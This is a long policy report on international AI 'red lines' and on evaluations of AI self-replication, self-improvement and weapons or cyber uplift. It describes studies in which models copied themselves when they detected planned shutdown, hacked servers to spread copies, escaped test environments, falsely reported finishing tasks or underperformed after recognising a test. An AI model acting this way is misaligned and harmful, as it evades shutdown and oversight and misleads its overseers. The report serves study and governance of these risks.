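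The scientists asked for proof of safety from developers, red lines that an international body could help verify, and research into systems that are safe by design rather than through safeguards added afterwards. The new red lines were to cover behaviour, whereas the Beijing list had dealt largely with abilities. Behaviour is easier to observe, at least when a system isn't hiding it, and a ban on behaviour lets companies keep building more capable models. But nobody breaches such a line until a system has done something dangerous.

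As in Beijing, the participants presented their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. More is known about Hinton's other meetings that week. Before the conference, Hinton, Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Microsoft adviser Craig Mundie met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told officials that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the loss of control at both meetings but notes that neither readout specifies the risks discussed. The meetings are good evidence of attention near the top of the Chinese system, but not of influence on policy.

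Another group had recently agreed on something less contentious, a set of priorities for safety research. The Singapore Consensus, which researchers first published in May 2025 after a conference in Singapore, covers how to assess risks, how to build trustworthy systems and how to keep control of them after release. Bengio, Russell, Xue and Zhang all helped to write it. Scientists who work for competing companies or countries can sign a research agenda without asking anyone to stop doing anything, so the Consensus provides little evidence about whether their employers or governments would accept a limit.

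### London, April 2026

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held the fifth meeting at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. By then the scientists had a more immediate worry, cyberattacks. They predicted that within a year people "with minimal capacity" and no state backing would gain some of a state's hacking abilities. They wrote that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, and they expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears only near the end of their statement, among the dangers for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

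Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in English and Chinese. On cyberattacks, the signatories asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure, and to build their own capacity to test what AI models can do. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" to support these measures because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Defenders would get early access to a dangerous model so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them, and developers would check the identity of anyone using the most capable systems.

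The signatories wanted developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can remove the safeguards. The signatories also asked governments to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Both measures would help even if only the United States or only China adopted them, but the signatories said the two countries had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

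The London statement does not use the words "red line" or repeat the request for a third of research budgets. In Beijing, the signatories had said that no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. In London, they reported that leading models already outperformed experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, and that controlled studies had found that models substantially helped people plan virology experiments. They did not say whether the models had crossed the Beijing red line. Only tests against an agreed threshold could determine that. They also did not call for the shutdowns that the Oxford group had wanted.

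The change may have made the scientists more useful to governments, because a ministry can start protecting water systems immediately but can do little with a ban on power seeking. The change also makes the scientists' influence harder to isolate, because Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington that spring, gave officials and scientists the same reason to worry at the same time.

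### Who writes the statements, and who is missing

IDAIS participants write their statements quickly. In Beijing they agreed on a text in a day. In Venice they spent the first half of the meeting on their statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the London group drafted and signed its statement over three days. The texts are so detailed that somebody probably brought a draft, but the organisers' accounts do not identify the drafters or describe what the participants disagreed about.

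The Venice text that Gardels printed says that funding for independent safety and verification research should eventually amount to a third of AI research and development, while the version that IDAIS issued says "a significant fraction". Somebody evidently changed the target around the time of the meeting, perhaps because a third looked unrealistic.

The London statement has the opposite problem, since nobody seems to have compared its English and Chinese versions closely. The English original gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A more important difference is in a footnote defining "non-state actors". In English, they include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In Chinese, they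 are actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks for a government could therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. If diplomats ever copied this language into an agreement, they would have to settle whether it covers such companies.

The signatories do not speak for their governments or companies. A few have held office or advise people in office, but none could commit the US or Chinese government to anything. Executives from several Chinese companies signed the Beijing red lines, but nobody from a leading American developer did. Bowman signed in Venice, but his signature did not commit Anthropic.

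The IDAIS participants are also not a fair sample of AI scientists. The organisers invited people to a meeting about catastrophic risks, and people who consider those risks fanciful have little reason to attend. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears of extinction. Most of the Western participants come from North America and Britain, and hardly any come from the poorer countries that would have to live under a global regime. An IDAIS statement does show that eminent scientists in both countries can agree on a text about extreme risks. This is useful to an official who has heard that only the other side's scientists, or only its propagandists, believe in those risks.

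### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025 a separate campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, tried to take red lines to a larger public. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (an AI governance non-profit) and CHAI organised it and launched it as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Its roughly 200 initial backers demanded an agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines that work in practice and strong enforcement.

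Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Xue all signed, so the Call is partly the IDAIS network addressing a wider audience. It also drew people IDAIS had lacked, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed by mid-2026. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed as a company, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

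The Call got an early mention at the UN when the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa referred to it in a speech at the Assembly, as The Verge Today reported. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He was objecting to who would draw the lines, which leaves room for limits that Washington sets itself or agrees directly with Beijing. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that other speakers in the same debate, including Britain's deputy prime minister, called for formal controls on military AI. Axios (2025) found that participants from China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event held alongside the Assembly to discuss red lines,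 but no US officials did.

China was warmer towards the UN. *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), delivered on 25 September, praised the UN's decision to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. This praise fell short of accepting a red line. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) summarised the same speech as a defence of every country's right to develop AI and a warning against using the technology to maintain "hegemony", Beijing's usual word for American dominance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* argues that the Communist Party sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain soft power. If so, China would have backed the UN process even without the scientists' statements.

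As of early December 2026, the Call looks almost certain to miss its deadline. Its organisers had hoped that the new UN panel would publish a brief on red lines and that governments would discuss them at the first UN dialogue, in Geneva in July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the panel's chairs made no policy recommendations for fear of politicising its evidence. Both chairs, Bengio and Ressa, had signed the Call. The United States sent a White House adviser to the dialogue, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The dialogue will not meet again until May 2027. The last summit of the year on the organisers' calendar is the G20, which the United States will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

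The organisers' website suggests easier targets for the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by a group of willing states launching them. Either would be the start of an agreement, far short of the enforceable one that the signatories demanded. The organisers also report six workshops in six months and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. Some of their other claims need care. For example, they list Pope Francis's support for binding limits on AI among the developments since the launch, but he died five months before the launch.

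### Can anyone enforce a line this vague?

Critics can fairly complain that such statements are too vague to bind anyone, even if governments adopted them word for word. A company accused of letting its model "unduly" gain influence could argue for years about what "unduly" means. The Call is vaguer than the Beijing list because its organisers offer examples, such as bans on self-replicating systems and on AI control of nuclear launches, but endorse none of them.

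Many people who favour red lines share this worry. In December 2025 The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed discussion in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that many of them thought red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical ways to check compliance. They saw no obvious place to draw a line on self-improvement, since companies already use AI to improve AI. They also expected governments to claim exemptions for national security, and doubted that an inspector could tell a person who really controls a weapon from one who approves whatever the machine recommends.

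The organisers reply that the vagueness is deliberate. They want governments to accept first that some things are off limits, and then have scientists and diplomats work out the definitions together. They say this work has begun for some red lines. For example, OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Regulators could start by holding companies to promises like this.

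Participants in the London discussion preferred such gradual steps to waiting for a treaty. Governments could write red lines into their contracts for buying AI, or license independent certifiers to test models against official safety limits. Companies that failed the tests would risk losing their operating licences. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the Call's lead organisers, still eventually wants an independent global institution "with teeth".

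The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 as proof that rivals can agree on bans. Both treaties prohibit a whole class of weapons in fairly plain language. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention, which has never had an inspectorate, and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Under the chemical convention, which does have an inspectorate, states have destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

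## The red line on AI systems that copy or improve themselves

In December 2024, nine months after the IDAIS scientists proposed their red lines in Beijing, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI models had crossed one of them. The models had copied themselves when told to. Whether that crosses the red line depends on how one interprets its two-sentence text.

### What the words forbid

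According to IDAIS, an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The red line also covers creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

The words "be able to" make this a limit on ability. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the line as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". This version is much weaker because it allows a system to have the ability as long as it waits for permission, and it no longer mentions assistance.

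"Copy" has a fairly clear meaning for an open-weight model. The model copies itself by putting its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs them on another machine, then starting the software. Claude and GPT run on servers that their developers control, so they would first have to steal their own weights. A looser definition that counted each new session of a model as a copy would be too broad. Ordinary products would cross the red line every day, because AI agents often start more sessions of the same model to divide up work.

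The phrase "approval and assistance" is harder to interpret. Read literally, it requires both, so a model that can copy itself with full permission but no help crosses the line. What counts as help is also unclear. Suppose an engineer rents a server, gives a model the password and types one sentence asking for a copy. The developer could argue that the engineer assisted, because the model couldn't have made the copy without the server, while a regulator could answer that the model did all the skilled work.

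The red line covers building systems of "similar or greater abilities," so developers can't get around it by having a model build a slightly different successor. A model that builds much weaker systems doesn't cross the line, however many it builds. Nobody has said how close in ability a new system must be to count as "similar."

### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on the same device, and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a second system was running that worked like the first and didn't depend on it. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

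With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. This uncertainty matters little for a limit on ability, because a single success is enough to break it. Neither model ever refused. In three trials Llama did not identify what a working copy required, and in one failure a system identified a possible technical conflict and shut down the process running its own model.

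OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their models could do few of the tasks involved. Pan and colleagues largely followed the companies' methods but prompted the models they tested to plan three steps ahead. They suspected that the companies' tests had not revealed everything their models could do.

The team's second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covers 32 systems, again with ten trials each. This time the copy had to run in a separate virtual machine. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, although one passage gives the number as nine. The best two, from Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded in seven trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Every system whose model scored below a certain level on a test of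 general ability failed, which suggests that developers may give models this skill just by making them more capable.

One objection is that a system has not escaped if it only copies files onto a machine it already controls. In the main experiments, people ordered the copying. In the second set, they also supplied the login for the target machine. The team's definition covers only copying to a device that the system "has access to". The models' weights were public, so an ordinary script could have made the same copies.

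This objection works well against the alarm but less well against the claim in the first paper's title, because the Beijing red line does not mention escape. If one order and a borrowed machine don't count as assistance, the models crossed it. But the team also warned that copies might "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings", and ten trials on an isolated computer provide no evidence for that.

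Another of their tests came closer to the danger people worry about. While working on an unrelated task, some systems came across signs that people meant to shut them down and copied themselves without being instructed to. In the first paper's shutdown test, by contrast, the researchers had added code instructing the system to copy itself when someone tried to stop it.

### What a real escape would take

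*RepliBench*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in April 2025, treats copying as one part of autonomous replication, which it splits into four abilities. A model would have to get its own weights out of a protected environment, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep running there without people regaining control. The Fudan experiments tested the third ability, with few or no obstacles to the other three.

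RepliBench tests these abilities separately in 20 groups of tasks, using simulated versions of services such as payment processors where possible. A task counts as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine groups when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. Every model failed the identity check that banks use to verify new customers.

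According to the institute, a model that can't do one of the parts probably can't replicate in the real world, but a model that can do all of them might still fail to combine them. The scores may also be too low, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not begun, or refused to continue after detecting that the environment was simulated.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 groups, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were good at the early steps, such as buying computing power, and poor at installing themselves and staying installed. The institute still thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It also defines self-replication as copying that nobody explicitly prompted, which would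 rule out most of the Fudan trials.

### The results of 2026

In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave an AI agent less help than the Fudan team had given. In their paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the agent had no login and had to find a weakness in a server, break in and leave a working copy of a model there.

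| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
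| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. Under the Beijing wording, Claude Opus 4.6 probably did not cross the line, even though it was by far the best at the task, because the system it installed was weaker than itself. The small Qwen model did cross the line, or came very close.

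In a further test, the researchers gave a single prompt to the small Qwen model on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the prompt.

The conditions were still easy, since each server had one simple flaw and no other defences, and the prompt told the model to break in and copy itself. Refusals stopped more than half of the larger Qwen model's runs, but the model is open-weight, and the AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's training to refuse. Outside experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that they worried less about AI escaping control on its own than about criminals using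 such agents.

In October, Anthropic published its own warning that small models may be months away from being able to spread between household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). In simplified tests with some security steps removed, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, whose chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. Anthropic said "a replicator like this would be challenging to shut down," according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

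AI systems have also escaped without copying themselves. Anthropic's Mythos got out of a test environment, but Air and colleagues point out that it did not move its weights. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an unreleased OpenAI model had hacked its way out of its test environments and taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system that escapes this way may well cross the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, but it does not cross the one on replication unless it can also copy itself.

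On a literal reading, some open-weight models had crossed the replication line by May 2026 at the latest. But the Palisade and Anthropic tests do not show that a model would, unprompted, copy itself onto a well-defended network and keep running there.

### When AI builds the next AI

The red line also covers self-improvement. Models don't usually rewrite their own weights, but they increasingly help build their successors. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change before it is merged.

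Writing more code does not necessarily speed up research, because code is only part of the work. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to a summary on the website of Webull, a brokerage. The company rated the risk from automated research as low and said its models had not reached its threshold for extra safeguards. It was less confident than before, because its models were getting too good for its most concrete tests to measure further improvement.

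Outsiders can't easily check such a judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Part of that evidence was a staff survey, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of one person's answer.

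On this evidence, nobody has crossed the self-improvement line. People still provide both approval and assistance by deciding which models to train, choosing many of the experiments and paying for the computers.

But a company could go on saying this almost indefinitely. In a laboratory where AI agents design, run and judge every experiment, a manager might click "approve" once a month on a training run that the manager does not understand. The approval is explicit, and the company could count the click, or paying for the electricity, as assistance. On that reading, a developer never crosses the line as long as it employs someone to approve the runs. A regulator could close the gap by listing the decisions that people must make themselves, such as what a new model is trained to do, and by requiring evidence that they sometimes say no.

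A strict reading, in which the line forbids even the ability to self-improve without people, has a different problem. Someone has to check whether a system has that ability, and the most direct test is to let it try to improve itself without people, which is what the line is meant to prevent.

### What AI researchers think of the line

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good response.

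Several of their objections apply to the Beijing wording. One pointed out that even a compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, improves software automatically, so it is hard to say where self-improvement starts. A researcher at a leading company expected that getting anyone to verify compliance would be "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would require an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. Another worry was that a line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be of any use. A former company researcher was more favorable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

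Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much AI research a company has automated. Five clearly preferred this to fixed limits. Reports would not stop a company from crossing the red line, but without them a government might never learn that it had. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for their own use.

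The study is small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews took place before AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, so opinions may have shifted since. One participant, a professor from China, said people there thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, was impossible or years away. If Chinese officials think the same, they have little reason to press for the second half of the red line, on self-improvement.

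### What governments and companies did about it

Governments listed replication as a risk in official texts before anyone announced that a model had crossed the line. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at the AI summit in Seoul issued a statement that included autonomous replication "without explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks from AI. The United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed it, but China did not. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces efforts to set thresholds for intolerable AI risks to that statement and to the promises 16 AI developers made at the same summit.

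The Seoul phrase is very close to the "explicit human approval and assistance" of the Beijing line. It could have reached Seoul through Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Beijing statement and chaired the scientific report prepared for the summit. But the ministers also used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which came from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, an early American study by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues of whether AI agents could acquire resources and copy themselves. The drafters may have taken the idea from that study and the qualifying phrase from IDAIS, or written the phrase themselves. Earlier drafts of the Seoul statement could show which.

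In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, issued an AI Safety Governance Framework that listed self-replication among the ways humans might lose control of AI. In October President Biden used his national security memorandum on AI to direct the US AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models, which is close to the red line on self-improvement. The Fudan team's announcement came in December, so it cannot have prompted any of these texts.

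After the announcement, the largest American developers did not tighten their rules on replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate. Anthropic downgraded the ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024, before the Fudan result, and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. In the second version of its framework, in April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a research category, which cannot hold up a release, but kept self-improvement in a category that can. The companies may have reasoned that copying is not very dangerous unless a model can also hack or do some other harm, but they relaxed this limit as evidence grew that models could cross it. Meta and Alibaba left the two models from the first Fudan paper online, though they could not have recalled existing copies.

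Hacking risks drew a quicker response. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that a new model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. It halted some internal activities involving the model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The same article reported that American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Like the shutdowns proposed at Oxford, such a switch would not stop copies on other people's machines.

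## The red line on help with weapons and cyberattacks

The Beijing list has one red line on weapons of mass destruction and another on cyberattacks. Under the first, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design such weapons. The second forbids only systems that can carry out seriously damaging attacks "autonomously". A model that lets one criminal do the work of ten therefore doesn't cross the cyber line as long as the criminal still has to direct each attack.

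The weapons line is oddly worded. It mentions designing weapons but not building them, although an amateur would probably find building harder. It also says that no system should "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". Only a state can do that, so IDAIS presumably meant that no system should help anyone violate the conventions. Because "actors" includes governments, the line read literally would also stop American and Chinese weapons laboratories from using AI to design better nuclear warheads, which neither government seems likely to accept.

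### What the weapons conventions already forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful purpose, and from helping other states get them. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and from helping anyone else do so. The United States and China belong to both conventions.

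Only states can join the two conventions, so neither binds an AI company directly. Each member has to pass its own laws to bind people and companies on its territory. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly make a biological weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation make one. The word "knowingly" protects AI developers, because a company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't know that one of them is planning an attack. The main thing the scientists' line would add to existing law is a duty on developers that applies whatever they know.

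### How much help is "substantial"?

Researchers try to answer this by measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to someone's ability to do harm. As in a drug trial, they assign people at random to work with or without AI, give everyone the same tasks and compare the results.

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. All participants could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The only laboratory training either group received was in safety.

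Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8 percent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

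Whether this uplift is substantial depends on a threshold that nobody has set. If a regulator set it at a doubling, the trial's best estimate would fall below the threshold, but the true effect could still exceed it. Because so few participants succeeded, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. It would also need to be faster, because the companies had already released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026.

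Results from tests done on a computer are more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. Because the Beijing line is about designing weapons, these tests may fit its wording better than a laboratory trial does.

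A common explanation for the gap between the two results is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and offered another explanation, which is that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 did better on the same kind of question, so the trial probably understates how much help a novice could get today.

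The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which Beam's developer compared the model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with one model or the other. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but ten people per group are too few to establish that. Comparing two models also can't show how much either helps relative to having no model.

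The test also gets easier to pass every year because it compares each new model with the best one that anyone can already download. If each new model is 20 percent more helpful than the last, no single release is a substantial increase, but four releases double the help available.

Novices also don't represent everyone who might misuse a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that a state programme may get less relative uplift than an amateur because it starts from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more when specialists with advanced equipment can use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a model may also underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial, which is the kind of behaviour the Beijing line on deception is meant to prevent.

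### Company thresholds in the United States and China

American developers have had to decide for themselves how much help with weapons and cyberattacks is too much. In July 2025 two Chinese organisations, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, proposed limits for China's developers in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The table shows the biological thresholds as of 2025.

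| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High": meaningful help for novices in making known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "Critical": help for experts in making highly dangerous new threats, or a system that does all the work itself | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
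| Anthropic (May 2025) | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Substantial help for state programmes with moderate resources | Stronger safeguards on use, and better protection of the weights against theft |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (July 2025) | Yellow line: an early warning of danger | Red line: for example, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" | Yellow: more protection and oversight. Red: possible limits on development or release |

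OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is a sensible fix for the problem with the Beam trial, because a rival's release can't make a new model look safer.

Both American companies have introduced stricter safeguards without having shown that a model crossed the lower threshold, because they could not rule it out. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent that July. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke et al., 2026) reports that several leading developers have recently added restrictions for the same reason. The safeguards include filters that check questions and answers for dangerous biology.

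This is more cautious than waiting for proof of harm, but less strict than what the scientists asked for. In Beijing they put the burden of proof on developers, so a company that couldn't rule out substantial help would not be allowed to release the model. Anthropic and OpenAI instead add safeguards and release it. In effect, this limits the model's behaviour rather than its ability, since the model still has the knowledge and the company relies on filters to keep the wrong people from getting it.

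Developers are also getting closer to the higher thresholds. Anthropic now calls its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons CB-2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that the company's Mythos model outscored three quarters of human participants on a biological design test, which Anthropic called a necessary but not sufficient early indicator of CB-2.

On hacking, OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Although Anthropic's 2025 policy set no fixed threshold for hacking, the company kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model could exploit unknown flaws. Fortune (2026) reported in July that access to a later version, Mythos 5, was also limited to a few companies, which use it to find and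 patch weaknesses in important software.

The Chinese framework covers hacking and loss of control as well as biology. Its biological red line looks stricter than the Beijing one because it omits the word "substantially", so even a good textbook, which lowers barriers a little, could cross it. But the tests probably matter more than the wording. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the framework prescribes benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Such tests measure what a model knows, which the laboratory trial showed can be far from what a novice achieves with the model's help.

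The scientists' statements probably influenced the framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in the month the framework came out, and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the resulting statement. The framework's yellow lines also resemble the early-warning thresholds, set short of the red lines, that the scientists had proposed in Venice the year before. But the similar language is weaker evidence than the overlap in people, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already using tiers of risk, and Chinese officials have long used "red line" for limits unrelated to AI, such as the minimum area of farmland the country must keep.

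The framework's publishers offer it as a voluntary model for developers, and the companies' own safety commitments in China are voluntary too. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make policies like this framework compulsory. Chinese law already requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, but the requirements mostly concern content, such as discrimination and political values. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore legally bound by their thresholds, though they set these themselves and can change them.

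### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot came closer to meeting the Beijing line by reducing what a model could do before releasing it. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an upgrade of Kimi K3. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes its gains to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. As this training went on, the model also got better at hacking.

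Maier (2026) reports that, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming. It then tested whether the model could take control of real software with recently disclosed flaws, allowing three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
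| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. As Maier says, 81 percent is still high for a model that anyone can download. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a company probably cannot remove much more hacking ability without making the model worse at the work customers pay for.

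Moonshot defended the result by saying that it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit rises whenever an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, which allows Moonshot to release a better one too a few months later.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company published the weights on Hugging Face in early November. A month later, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the institute's hardest one. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 had kept this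 level of ability from becoming generally available for about five months.

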